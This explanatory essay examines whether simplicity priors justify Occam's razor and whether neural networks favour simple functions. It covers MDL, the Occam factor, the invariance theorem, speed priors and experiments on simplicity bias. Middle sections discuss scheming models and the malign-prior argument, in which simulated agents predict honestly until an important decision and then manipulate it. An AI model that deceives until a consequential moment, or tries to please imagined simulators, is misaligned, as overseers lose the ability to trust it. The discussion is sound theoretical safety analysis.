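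Two-part codes are awkward for neural networks because, as Yang and colleagues point out, someone has to decide how precisely to write down each weight, and that decision affects the result. Prequential coding avoids this by never writing down the weights. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels for some images that they both have. They agree on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both of them then train on that batch, which gives them identical networks, and Alice encodes the next batch using the new predictions. As the predictions improve, each label takes fewer bits. By the end, Bob can reconstruct the trained network, although Alice has sent only labels.

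By this measure, a model is simple if the learner can reach it from few examples. Suppose there are three classes, so that each label takes about 1.6 bits to encode while the network is still guessing. If the network learns one rule after 50 examples and another after 500, and makes almost no mistakes from then on, the labels take about 80 bits to encode for the first rule and 790 for the second.

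Yang and colleagues subtract the bits needed to encode the labels using the final network, and call the remainder the prequential regret. They prove that, under conditions that include a nearly perfect fit to the training data, its average is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The prequential regret correlated at 0.92 with how much worse each network did on new photographs than on its training set. But the new photographs came from the same source as the training set, so we can't infer from this correlation which rule a network will follow when two rules disagree only on other kinds of input.

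The result also depends on the learner. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues show in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence minimises the prequential code length, averaged over many tasks. But they note that a full count must include the description length of the learner itself, since a learner with the answers built in would need no examples. When a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, the learner is the whole trained model, which takes many bits to describe.

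### A penalty for flexibility

The universal prior and MDL penalise long descriptions. The Bayesian Occam factor instead penalises flexibility, as in Huemer's argument about lines and parabolas.

Suppose ten coin flips produce a particular sequence with 5 heads. A fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/1,024. If the coin's bias could instead be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, then each number of heads from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11. There are 252 equally likely sequences with 5 heads, so this one has a probability of 1/(11 × 252), or 1/2,772. If the two hypotheses started with equal priors, the fair coin is now 2.7 times as probable as the coin of unknown bias.

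MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, expresses a flexible hypothesis's score as its best fit times an Occam factor. In the coin example, the best-fitting bias is exactly one half, which gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,024. The Occam factor is 1,024/2,772, or about 0.37, and comes from averaging in the biases that fit less well. The flexible hypothesis can still score higher than the fair coin. If the sequence had contained 9 heads, the flexible hypothesis would have given it a probability of 1/110, about nine times what the fair coin gives.

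The penalty can be enormous. MacKay considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits the rule "add 4" and also fits a rule that calculates each number from the cube and square of the previous one. The odds favour "add a whole number" by about forty million to one if the two families of rules have equal priors and the numbers in them have fairly arbitrary ranges.

The Occam factor does not favour short descriptions. The hypotheses that a coin's bias is 0.5 and that it is 0.4837261 have no adjustable parameters, so both have an Occam factor of 1. They also give the 5-head sequence almost the same probability (1/1,024 and about 1/1,029). A code that writes out the seven decimal digits would need about 23 extra bits for the second hypothesis. Similarly, the colour rule and the shape rule both fit the training labels perfectly and have no adjustable parameters, so the Occam factor can't separate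 them, though a prior based on description length might.

*It's all in your head* (2026) describes the Occam factor as an automatic razor, in contrast to the manual one in Jeffreys's 1921 work with Wrinch. The automatic razor does not require the assumption that the world is simple, but it does not favour one solution over another when both are equally rigid. Choosing between those solutions depends entirely on the manual razor, and therefore on the choice of language.

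### Short in which language?

The invariance theorem is the standard reply to the worry that this choice of language is arbitrary. A Lisp program can run on a machine that runs Python if it is preceded by a Lisp interpreter written in Python. A string's complexity in Python is therefore at most its complexity in Lisp plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in reverse. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* calls K "an excellent universal complexity measure".

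But adding c bits to K divides the prior by 2ᶜ. An interpreter of 1,000 bits would be small, about 125 characters of text, yet it could change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A 10-bit advantage changes the weight by a factor of only about 1,000, which is negligible in comparison.

The constant also has no upper limit. Someone could build a universal machine that outputs our 1,000 random coin flips when its program is the single bit 0 and treats anything after an initial 1 as an ordinary program. On this machine the random string has a complexity of 1. *Solomonoff induction* explains that the complexity per bit converges if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, but the difference "can be literally anything" if we fix the string and then choose the machines. The second case is the relevant one for alignment, where we ask which of two given solutions is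 simpler. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) adds that the theorem gives no information about the speed of convergence.

We could insist on a natural machine, perhaps one for which a short interpreter exists. But the interpreter has to be short on some other machine, so this "just pushes the choice" back a step, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The choice matters even more for agents than for predictors. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to decide what to do, and no invariance theorem is known for it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe machines that would make AIXI misbehave drastically. (A separate argument holds that the universal prior is malign, because some short programs might contain agents with an interest in its predictions.)

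In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith suspects that people often assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective thing that different measures of simplicity all track imperfectly. He grants that the measures often agree but doesn't want to rely on this agreement, since it could have many explanations.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented an example of the problem. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2040, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined from 2040 onwards. The green hypothesis seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But another language could have "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Its speakers would have to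 define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. On a machine with basic instructions of this kind, the universal prior would favour the grue hypothesis.

*On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) offers a partial reply. We can always make a theory very short by inventing the right concepts, but we may then be unable to measure them. The article proves that this happens for one theory involving chaos. The reply doesn't rule out grue, though, because anyone can tell whether something is grue by checking its colour and the date.

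With neural networks, the network's design and the training algorithm effectively determine the language in which simplicity is measured. For the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained, colour was simpler than shape. This makes claim (a), that training prefers solutions that are simple in some sense, less arbitrary. It doesn't support claim (c), that simpler theories are more likely to be true, because a network for which grue was simpler than green would predict blue emeralds just as readily.

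### Convergence or computability

Defenders of the universal prior can reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Every universal prior gives some weight to every computable pattern, so if the data come from a computable source, any two will almost certainly end up making the same predictions. Someone using the grue machine would expect blue emeralds in 2040, but would start to expect green ones after seeing enough of them.

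Another complaint is that nobody can calculate the universal prior. The usual reply is that we can approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. *Solomonoff induction* discusses a 2023 argument by the philosopher Neth that defenders can't use both this reply and the reply to the previous complaint.

The objection rests on a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it, and its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step. Every computable approximation therefore fails on some computable pattern. Two approximations can fail on different patterns, so their predictions might never converge. Relying on convergence requires an uncomputable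 prior, which nobody can use. Anyone who uses an approximation instead still has to defend their choice of language.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much worse an approximation can predict than the ideal mixture. Suppose a predictor's expected log loss is η bits worse than the mixture's, averaged over environments weighted by the universal prior. Its excess prediction error is then also of order η on average, but it can reach the order of η × 2ᴷ in some environments of complexity K. When K is 30, 2ᴷ is about a billion. An approximate universal predictor could therefore do very badly on a complicated pattern to which the prior assigns low probability, even if it does very well on average.

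### What does the work?

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that the regret bound does not justify Occam's razor, even though it shows that a predictor that favours short programs does nearly as well as the best of them. The real assumption is effectiveness, roughly that some algorithm could have generated the data. This is a substantive assumption about the world, but it isn't a preference for simple algorithms over complicated ones.

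*Solomonoff induction* makes the argument more precise. The predictor is reliable because the mixture always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each hypothesis gives them. This inequality, in the second line of the proof above, holds for any positive weights. If we swapped the weights of a 100-bit program and a 10,000-bit program, the predictor would still converge on every computable pattern, but it would learn the first program's pattern more slowly and the second's faster.

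An advocate of simplicity might answer that the speed of learning is what matters. Lang's post describes a sense in which the universal prior is the best available. For any rival prior that a computer can approximate from below, the universal prior gives every hypothesis at least some fixed fraction of the rival's weight. But the swapped prior meets this standard equally well, because the fraction can be as small as we like. Sterkenburg also notes that any computable predictor corresponds to some code, and so has a "simplicity bias" in that code. The advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has no content until someone specifies the code.

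*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) tries to prove Occam's razor by assuming that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program, an assumption with no apparent bias towards simplicity. Among all 1,000-bit programs, 2⁹⁰⁰ consist of a given 100-bit program followed by 900 bits that the machine ignores. A 200-bit program has only 2⁸⁰⁰ such extensions, so its universe is far less probable. Conversely, if a great many long programs generate the same universe, a short one must generate it too. The reasoning is sound, but the equal probabilities apply to the programs of a particular machine, and on another machine more of the programs would generate other universes.

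A much weaker version of Occam's razor holds in any language, even the grue one. As Huemer points out, probabilities over an endless list must eventually shrink towards zero, so hypotheses with very long descriptions must have very low priors. This doesn't determine how quickly the priors fall. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, naming model number k on an infinite list takes about 2 log k + 1 bits, which corresponds to a prior of 1/(2k²). *Typicality Defended* (2007) considers a prior that falls at this rate and another that halves at each step. The tenth hypothesis gets 1/100 of the first one's weight under the former and 1/512 under the latter.

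The weak razor may not apply to real neural networks. As *Scheming AIs* mentions in a footnote, a network on a real computer has a finite number of possible parameter settings, so a prior could always give more complicated settings higher probability.

### Simple by definition

Carlsmith also warns against using "simpler" in a way that makes Occam's razor true by definition. Suppose a town has a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so one bit of evidence is enough to establish it. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is much less probable and needs more bits. If we call the first hypothesis simpler just because it is more probable, we are using what Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity". Occam's razor is supposed to be the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent measure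 are more probable.

The mistake is easy to make because every probability distribution defines a code. Suppose a company's training runs produced schemers 99 times out of 100. We could design a code in which "schemer" takes one bit and "honest model" takes seven, and then say that training favours simplicity. That claim would add nothing to the original statistic and would not help us predict what a different training run will produce.

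Yang and colleagues' theorem comes close to this, since it measures the description length of a network's weights under the distribution that training produces. A short description is then just a likely result of training. Their experimental correlation is not trivial, because they measured performance on new photographs separately. But testing claim (a) requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the results of training, such as the compressed size of a file under a program chosen beforehand.

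## What would syntactic and ontological simplicity be in a trained network?

To test whether training favours simple solutions, we need a way to measure how simple a trained network is. Philosophers distinguish a theory's elegance (simple principles) from its parsimony (few entities). Applying this distinction to networks is not an established practice, and this section proposes a way to do it. The two measures of elegance come from Carlsmith, who doesn't describe them as measures of elegance. The measures of parsimony, and the comparisons between addition, chess and planets, extend the philosophers' idea to new cases.

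### Code length and parameters

The closest thing a network has to a theory's principles is the algorithm its weights carry out. Carlsmith describes two ways to measure how simple that algorithm is. Re-writing simplicity is how short the algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity is how few of the network's parameters the algorithm uses. Carlsmith adds that Hubinger, who mostly relies on the first, doesn't always separate them clearly.

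Re-writing simplicity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, so it depends on the choice of language in the same way. It also assumes that we can describe what the network does more briefly than by listing its weights, since otherwise the rewritten program would just be the network again. Carlsmith finds it an interesting question how well simplicity arguments would hold up without this assumption.

Parameter simplicity doesn't require a choice of programming language, and it concerns a resource that training has to allocate. Parameters that one job doesn't need are available for others, so a solution that uses few of them can improve the model's overall performance. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to expect training to favour simplicity, but calls the notion "hazier" and leaves open how to measure it. (Candidates include the overall size of the weights and the local learning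 coefficient.)

The two measures can differ. In Python, you can write an operation once and repeat it a hundred times with a loop. In an ordinary network, the input passes through each layer once and each layer has its own weights, so repeating an operation in a hundred layers takes a hundred copies of the weights that perform it. So an algorithm that is very short in Python may use a lot of parameters in a network.

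### The things a network represents

Baker, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes the distinction as one between simplicity of theory and simplicity of world. The natural counterpart of a simple world is a network that represents few things, or few kinds of thing. We could count features, which are properties of the input such as an edge in a picture. We could count latent variables, which the network has to infer because the input doesn't contain them, such as a speaker's mood. Or we could count the objects in its world model, the part of the network that represents how its surroundings work. We again have to choose between counting individuals and counting kinds, since a chess network might represent 32 pieces but only six kinds of piece.

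Representing something is different from treating it as real. On Quine's definition, a theory is committed only to things whose existence it entails. A language model has to represent Sherlock Holmes to answer questions about the stories, but it isn't committed to a real detective if it treats the stories as fiction. A count of features would therefore be a poor measure of parsimony in Quine's sense, because we would also need to know which features stand for things the model treats as real.

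A network also stores its principles and its entities in the same place, the weights. Suppose part of a network predicts the positions of the planets. Each planet needs seven parameters (one for its mass, three for its position and three for its velocity), so adding Neptune takes seven more. Changing the law of gravity to fit Uranus's orbit would also take some parameters. We could in principle compare the two counts, whereas Le Verrier had no common unit for comparing a new planet with a new law.

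But parameter simplicity penalises only the entities that a network has to specify one by one. A rule that fills a box with a billion gas molecules may need no more parameters than a rule that fills it with ten. Similarly, the worlds of many-worlds quantum mechanics all follow from one equation. So a solution can be simple in its parameters and still have an enormous ontology.

### Runtime cost

Neither elegance nor parsimony measures how much computation a solution needs each time it runs. Suppose a model has to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999. It could store all one million answers in a table, which takes 11 million bits at 11 bits per answer. Or it could use the column method taught in school, which takes perhaps a few thousand bits of code and also works for longer numbers. The column method is far more elegant, but it needs three rounds of adding and carrying instead of one look-up.

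Whether the table or the column method is more parsimonious depends on whether we count entities or kinds of entity. The table contains a million entries, all of the same kind. The column method has far fewer entities but more kinds, since it uses digits, columns and a carry. The carry is a latent variable because it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Search makes the difference in runtime much larger. A basic chess program tries every sequence of legal moves up to some limit and picks the move that leads to the best position. If each position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 final positions, and looking six ahead means examining 729 million. Changing the limit from 4 to 6 alters one character of the program but multiplies the work by 900. A program that relies on thousands of stored rules of thumb has a much longer description but can answer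 almost at once. The positions the first program examines are only possibilities, so on Quine's definition they don't make it less parsimonious.

Carlsmith discusses runtime as "speed costs" and warns that we may not be able to separate it cleanly from complexity. Extra reasoning may require extra weights as well as extra time. A model can also store a conclusion instead of working it out again for every input, which saves time but may use parameters. In an ordinary network, the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can carry out on each pass, so a solution that needs more steps is unavailable however short its code is. Language models that write out their reasoning can partly get round this limit, since they make a new pass for each word or part of a word.

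### A short program with a world inside it

The three measures differ most when a short program simulates a whole physics, because the program is slow to run and the simulation may contain many things. A standard example is John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules fit in a few bytes in some programming languages, but the patterns they generate can be extremely rich, and in principle one can build a working computer out of them.

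The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used programs like this in a 2016 blog post to argue that the universal prior is malign, meaning that agents with their own goals may control some of its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument clearly. Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a camera will record, then makes an important decision based on the prediction.

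1. The prior weights programs by length and ignores runtime, so a short program that simulates an entire universe has a high weight.
2. Some of these universes contain agents. Evolution is a fairly simple process that could happen in many of them, and successful agents would gradually gain control of more of their universe.
3. The program also has to specify which part of its universe to output, such as one particular cell at regular intervals. Agents who discover that their physics is simple can infer that their universe has weight in the prior, and can guess which places are easiest to specify.
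4. By controlling those places, the agents control the program's predictions. They have a reason to do so if they care about what happens in universes where people act on such predictions. If the decision is about which program to run next, for instance, they might get copies of themselves into our world.
5. A program that makes wrong predictions loses its weight. The agents therefore simulate our universe and predict the camera accurately until a decision comes along that is worth influencing.

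Xu argues that a predictor that is accurate and then turns malign need not be more complicated than one that stays accurate. The code contains only the physics, and the agents work out the strategy for themselves, so the strategy adds no bits to the program.

Whether these programs outweigh the honest ones depends on how many bits each kind needs. An honest program might describe our universe and then the location of the camera. The malign program describes a different universe and an output channel, and its agents must then pick out our camera. They can ignore every place where nobody is making decisions with the prior, while the honest program has to distinguish the camera from places like the insides of stars and clouds of dust. The malign program has the advantage if specifying its universe and output channel takes fewer bits than this narrower search saves.

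Xu guesses that a Game of Life universe with intelligent life takes about 16 bytes (128 bits) to specify, including about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for the output channel. Xu also supposes that the agents concentrate on universes whose version of the prior gives them an especially high weight, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and on the one decision in a thousand that is important. Together these choices save 30 to 40 bits, so ignoring the places without decision-makers would have to save about another 90.

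It might well do so. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, and it takes about 268 bits to single out one of them. If only a trillion of those cubic metres contained decision-makers, singling out one of the trillion would take about 40 bits. But the 8-by-8 pattern is a guess, and Xu's range for the total goes up to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), far more than these savings. Xu points out that even this is small compared with the information we would have before an important decision, perhaps a megabyte. But honest programs have to account for the same information, so only the difference between the programs matters.

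### Objections to the argument

In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objects that the agents can't see the program's output. They can't learn from anything in their universe which events cause the program to write a 0, a 1 or nothing. Even a small machine with 80 relevant instructions has 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, equally likely possibilities. Cohen thinks sensible agents would not spend resources on such a blind guess.

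Christiano replies that the agents can use many channels at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or running physics experiments at unprecedented energies. An honest program also needs an output rule, and a rule for reading a camera's data is very complicated. In a Game of Life universe, the data might be the magnetisation of part of a moving hard drive, which would be an intricate pattern of cells. The agents can pick something much easier to read. This seems a good answer if the agents are determined to influence the prior, but it doesn't show that many agents would be.

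The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The agents live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use some practical substitute, which would probably favour fast programs and so give very little weight to one that has to simulate a whole universe before it makes a prediction. So although the agents can understand the practical substitutes, they can influence only the universal prior, and they can't work out what influence they want to have on it.

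A commenter compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals the government trusts and exploit them without building a copy of the government. Approximate knowledge might also be enough for the agents. nostalgebraist accepts this possibility but argues that the case for malignity depends on approximate knowledge being enough, and that its advocates haven't shown that it is.

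The agents may also have little reason to run the simulations, which would take computing power they could use for other things they value, and agents with opposite goals might cancel out each other's influence. Xu suggests that a hundred such civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence on average. This requires a lot of coordination between civilisations that are in different universes and can't communicate.

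In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth describes once thinking that the argument failed, because if the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, perhaps we should too. Wyeth now thinks the prior is flawed because it has no bias towards hypotheses on which a computer or a brain is doing the predicting. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. Under the prior, this is a surprising coincidence, and a universe whose agents deliberately simulate decision-makers would explain it. Wyeth compares this to arguing for God from the fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock.

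Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously illogical but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The other universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have great computing power and contain agents who care about distant universes. Even then, the malign program loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth's caution seems right, because the bit counts vary too widely to settle the matter. On Xu's guess of 16 bytes, the malign program is more than 100 bits ahead, but at the top of Xu's range it is thousands of bits behind.

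Carlsmith doubts that arguments about unlimited searches over programs should get much weight, if any, in predicting what ordinary training produces. A neural network can't simulate a universe for billions of years between answers. But Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, argues that the threat doesn't depend on literal simulation. A very capable AI that favours simple explanations might infer that it is probably in a simulation and then try to please the simulators. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the universal prior isn't needed and that a general argument about manipulating a powerful predictor would be enough.

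### Charging for time

An obvious response is to penalise slow programs. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's complexity measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log t(p, x), over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned a similar idea into a prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a variant based directly on Kt:

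- Universal prior: each program has a weight of 2^(−|p|).
- Kt variant: 2^(−|p|) / t.
- Schmidhuber's speed prior: about 2^(−2|p|) / t.

Suppose program A has 100 bits and takes 2⁵⁰ steps, and program B has 130 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps. The universal prior favours A by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The Kt variant favours B by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Schmidhuber's prior favours A again, by about a million, because it counts program length twice. So even if we penalise running time, we still have to decide how much time should count as much as one bit of length before we can determine which program is simpler.

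The speed penalty makes little difference to addition, since the table is 11 million bits long and saves only a few steps. It adds about 10 bits to the chess program when the limit rises from 4 to 6. It adds about 332 bits to a simulation that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which is more than twice the length of Xu's Game of Life program. But the penalty is also large for an honest program that simulates our own universe, because our universe is, according to a reply to Wyeth, an extremely inefficient way to compute anything. Under a speed prior, both kinds of program are likely to get less weight than fast approximations that don't simulate a universe.

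Filan and colleagues prove that the Kt variant gives a total probability of at most 1/t to all the strings that no program can output within t steps. The variant divides each program's weight by its running time, which is more than t for these strings, and the remaining factors add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. It can still learn a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, with a number of errors that grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length, so the limit for a million observations is only about twice the limit for a thousand. Unlike the universal prior, the speed priors are computable, but calculating either of them can take exponential time or worse.

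Anyone who uses a speed prior as a guide to truth makes a strong assumption about the world. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, accepts this and predicts that, if a process favouring fast computation generated our universe, apparently random events such as radioactive decay come from a fast pseudo-random generator. Large quantum computers would also work poorly, because they would need too much computation in parallel universes. The universal prior does not penalise slow computation, so choosing between the two priors partly means choosing between hypotheses about physics.

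Speed priors may not remove the malign agents either. Xu thinks that they probably reduce the agents' weight but that a universe with very fast agents might still dominate. Xu also reports Hubinger's argument that a fast program can contain slower parts. Suppose a program searches for a neural network and then uses it on 100 items, taking 10 steps per item. A network that took 5 steps per item would save 500 steps in total, but if finding it took 10,000 more steps, the fastest program overall would use the slower network. That network's spare computation could in principle serve some other purpose.

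### One desire and many beliefs

A comparison can leave out things other than runtime. Elliott Sober gives an example from psychology, which Baker discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Psychological egoism is the theory that everything we ultimately want is some benefit to ourselves. Motivational pluralism is the theory that we also have other ultimate desires, such as wanting our children to be well. Egoism seems simpler because it posits fewer kinds of ultimate desire, but Sober points out that it posits more beliefs about causes.

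Suppose a father helps his daughter with her homework. The pluralist can say that the father wants her to do well and believes his help will make this more likely. The egoist has to add that the father believes her success will make him feel good, since otherwise his selfish desire would give him no reason to help. If he also visits a sick friend and gives money to a stranger, the egoist has to attribute another such belief to him for each act. Egoism is therefore simpler if we count kinds of desire, but pluralism may be simpler if we count beliefs.

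The same problem arises in comparing a model that has one goal and a lot of instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how to achieve a goal) with a model that has separate tendencies to be honest, polite and careful. The first has fewer goals, but it needs some way to get from its goal to honesty, politeness and care. If it works this out each time, it takes longer to run. If it stores the conclusions, it may need parameters for each one, so it could end up needing as many parameters as the second model. Carlsmith makes a similar point about schemers, whose instrumental reasoning might require additional parameters as well as time.

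How much complexity the beliefs add also depends on what else the model has to represent. A capable model may already represent the effects of honesty and politeness because predicting how people behave requires it. In that case the single goal requires few new beliefs, and its main disadvantage is the extra time it takes to use them.

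## Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

A network's function is the pattern of answers it gives across all possible inputs. Two networks that always give the same answers have the same function, even if their weights are very different. Researchers can therefore test whether training favours simple functions without knowing what happens inside the network.

Neural networks can learn extremely complicated functions, so it isn't obvious that they prefer simple ones. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues gave the photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels, and ordinary networks learned all of them with only moderately more training. A network that can memorise random labels could also memorise the correct ones and do no better than chance on new photographs. In practice networks trained on correct labels do far better than chance, so something must favour some of the functions that fit the data over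 others.

### Drawing weights at random

Each setting of the weights gives one function, but many settings give the same function. Researchers call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Even before training, random weights produce a function more often if it takes up a larger share of the possible settings.

A tiny network shows how uneven the shares can be. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw both weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. A quarter of the time, both are negative and the network outputs 0 for every input. Another quarter of the time, both are positive and it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. If the weights have opposite signs, the output for (1, 1) depends on which weight is larger in size, which gives four more functions with a probability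 of 1/8 each. The other ten of the 16 possible functions never occur.

This network outputs 1 for none, one, two or three of its four possible input combinations, each with probability 1/4. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that the possible numbers of 1s are also equally likely for networks of this type with more inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so "always 0" has a probability of 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

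In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a larger network that can represent almost all of those 2¹²⁸ functions. They sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. The function ranked r had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one made up about 1.1% of the samples and the hundredth about 0.011%. If this pattern holds for the whole ranking, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Sampling the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

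To test whether the common functions were simple, they wrote each one as a string of 128 bits, its answers to the 128 inputs in numerical order. They measured the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression method published in 1976. The method goes through the string and adds an entry to a dictionary whenever a new pattern appears. The complexity is the number of entries, averaged over forward and backward passes, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 here. For example, 010101… needs three entries (0, 1 and a long repetition of 01), so its complexity is 21. A string of 128 zeros gets the minimum value, 7, and the most complex strings in a large random sample score about 179.

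Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. They got similar results when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, or by how often changing one input changes the output.

Some simple functions are rare. On five inputs, the function whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times has low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues never saw it in 100 million random draws. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) also points out that not all simple functions are likely. So low complexity seems to be necessary for high probability but not sufficient.

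### Does training keep the preference?

Guess-and-check means drawing random weights for a network until a set of them fits the data. Nobody trains useful networks this way, but the procedure is easy to analyse. It finds each function that fits the data with probability proportional to the function's prior, which here is the probability that random weights produce it.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent behaves in the same way. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, uses a small batch of examples at each step.) For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, and stopped each one when it first classified every training example correctly. They recorded how each network labelled a set of test items and counted how often each labelling occurred. They then used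 an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks to estimate how often guess-and-check would find the same labellings.

The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated across images, film reviews and radar data, several kinds of network, and several versions of gradient descent. The guess-and-check probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude and were much higher for simple functions. The paper concludes that the parameter-function map is the main reason trained networks predict well, and that gradient descent makes only secondary adjustments.

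This conclusion now looks too strong, at least for small training sets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that earlier tests conflicted. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess-and-check predicts worse than gradient descent, but they used at most 32 training examples. E. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that typical settings that fit the data often do at least as well as gradient descent.

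Pakman and colleagues tried sizes in between. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and a method from statistical physics that estimates how many of the possible settings have a given accuracy. For one network with about 76,000 weights, which learned to recognise handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
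| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would score 10%, so a typical setting that fits the data does generalise to some extent. Gradient descent does better, by 30 points with 30 images and by 13.5 points with 600. Across three network designs and two sets of images, the advantage generally shrank with more data but never disappeared. Gradient descent therefore has some preference of its own. This may not be a preference for simplicity, because the experiment measured accuracy, not complexity. The results may also differ for most networks, because their weights can take any value.

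### Weakening the bias on purpose

Another weakness of the early experiments was that researchers could not change the strength of the simplicity bias very much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to vary the strength of the bias.

The researchers used networks with ten layers of 40 units. Each unit applied an activation function called tanh, which squashes the unit's total input into the range from −1 to 1. They varied σ, which sets how widely the random starting weights are spread. When σ is small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. Physicists call this the ordered regime. When σ is above about 1, the network enters the chaotic regime, where each layer magnifies small differences between inputs.

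A chain of single units roughly illustrates how small and large weights differ in their effects. Each unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh. If the weight is 1, starting inputs of 0.01 and −0.01 barely change in three steps. If the weight is 8, they become almost exactly 1 and −1. A chaotic network, which has large weights, can therefore give unrelated answers to nearly identical inputs, and such a function needs a long description. In the limit of infinite depth and infinitely large weights, every function is equally likely.

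Mingard, Rees and colleagues compared σ = 1, at the border of the chaotic regime, with σ = 8. They returned to functions of seven inputs and drew 100 million sets of weights for each network. Even at σ = 8 the bias towards simple functions was strong, and they estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is so low that each of the simplest functions would appear only about once in 34 trillion draws, and nearly everything the σ = 8 network produced was complicated.

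This is because complicated functions are far more numerous. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so each extra bit doubles the number. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. The result at σ = 1 was close to this. If the bias were half as strong, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 would together be about 34 million times as likely as those of complexity 50.

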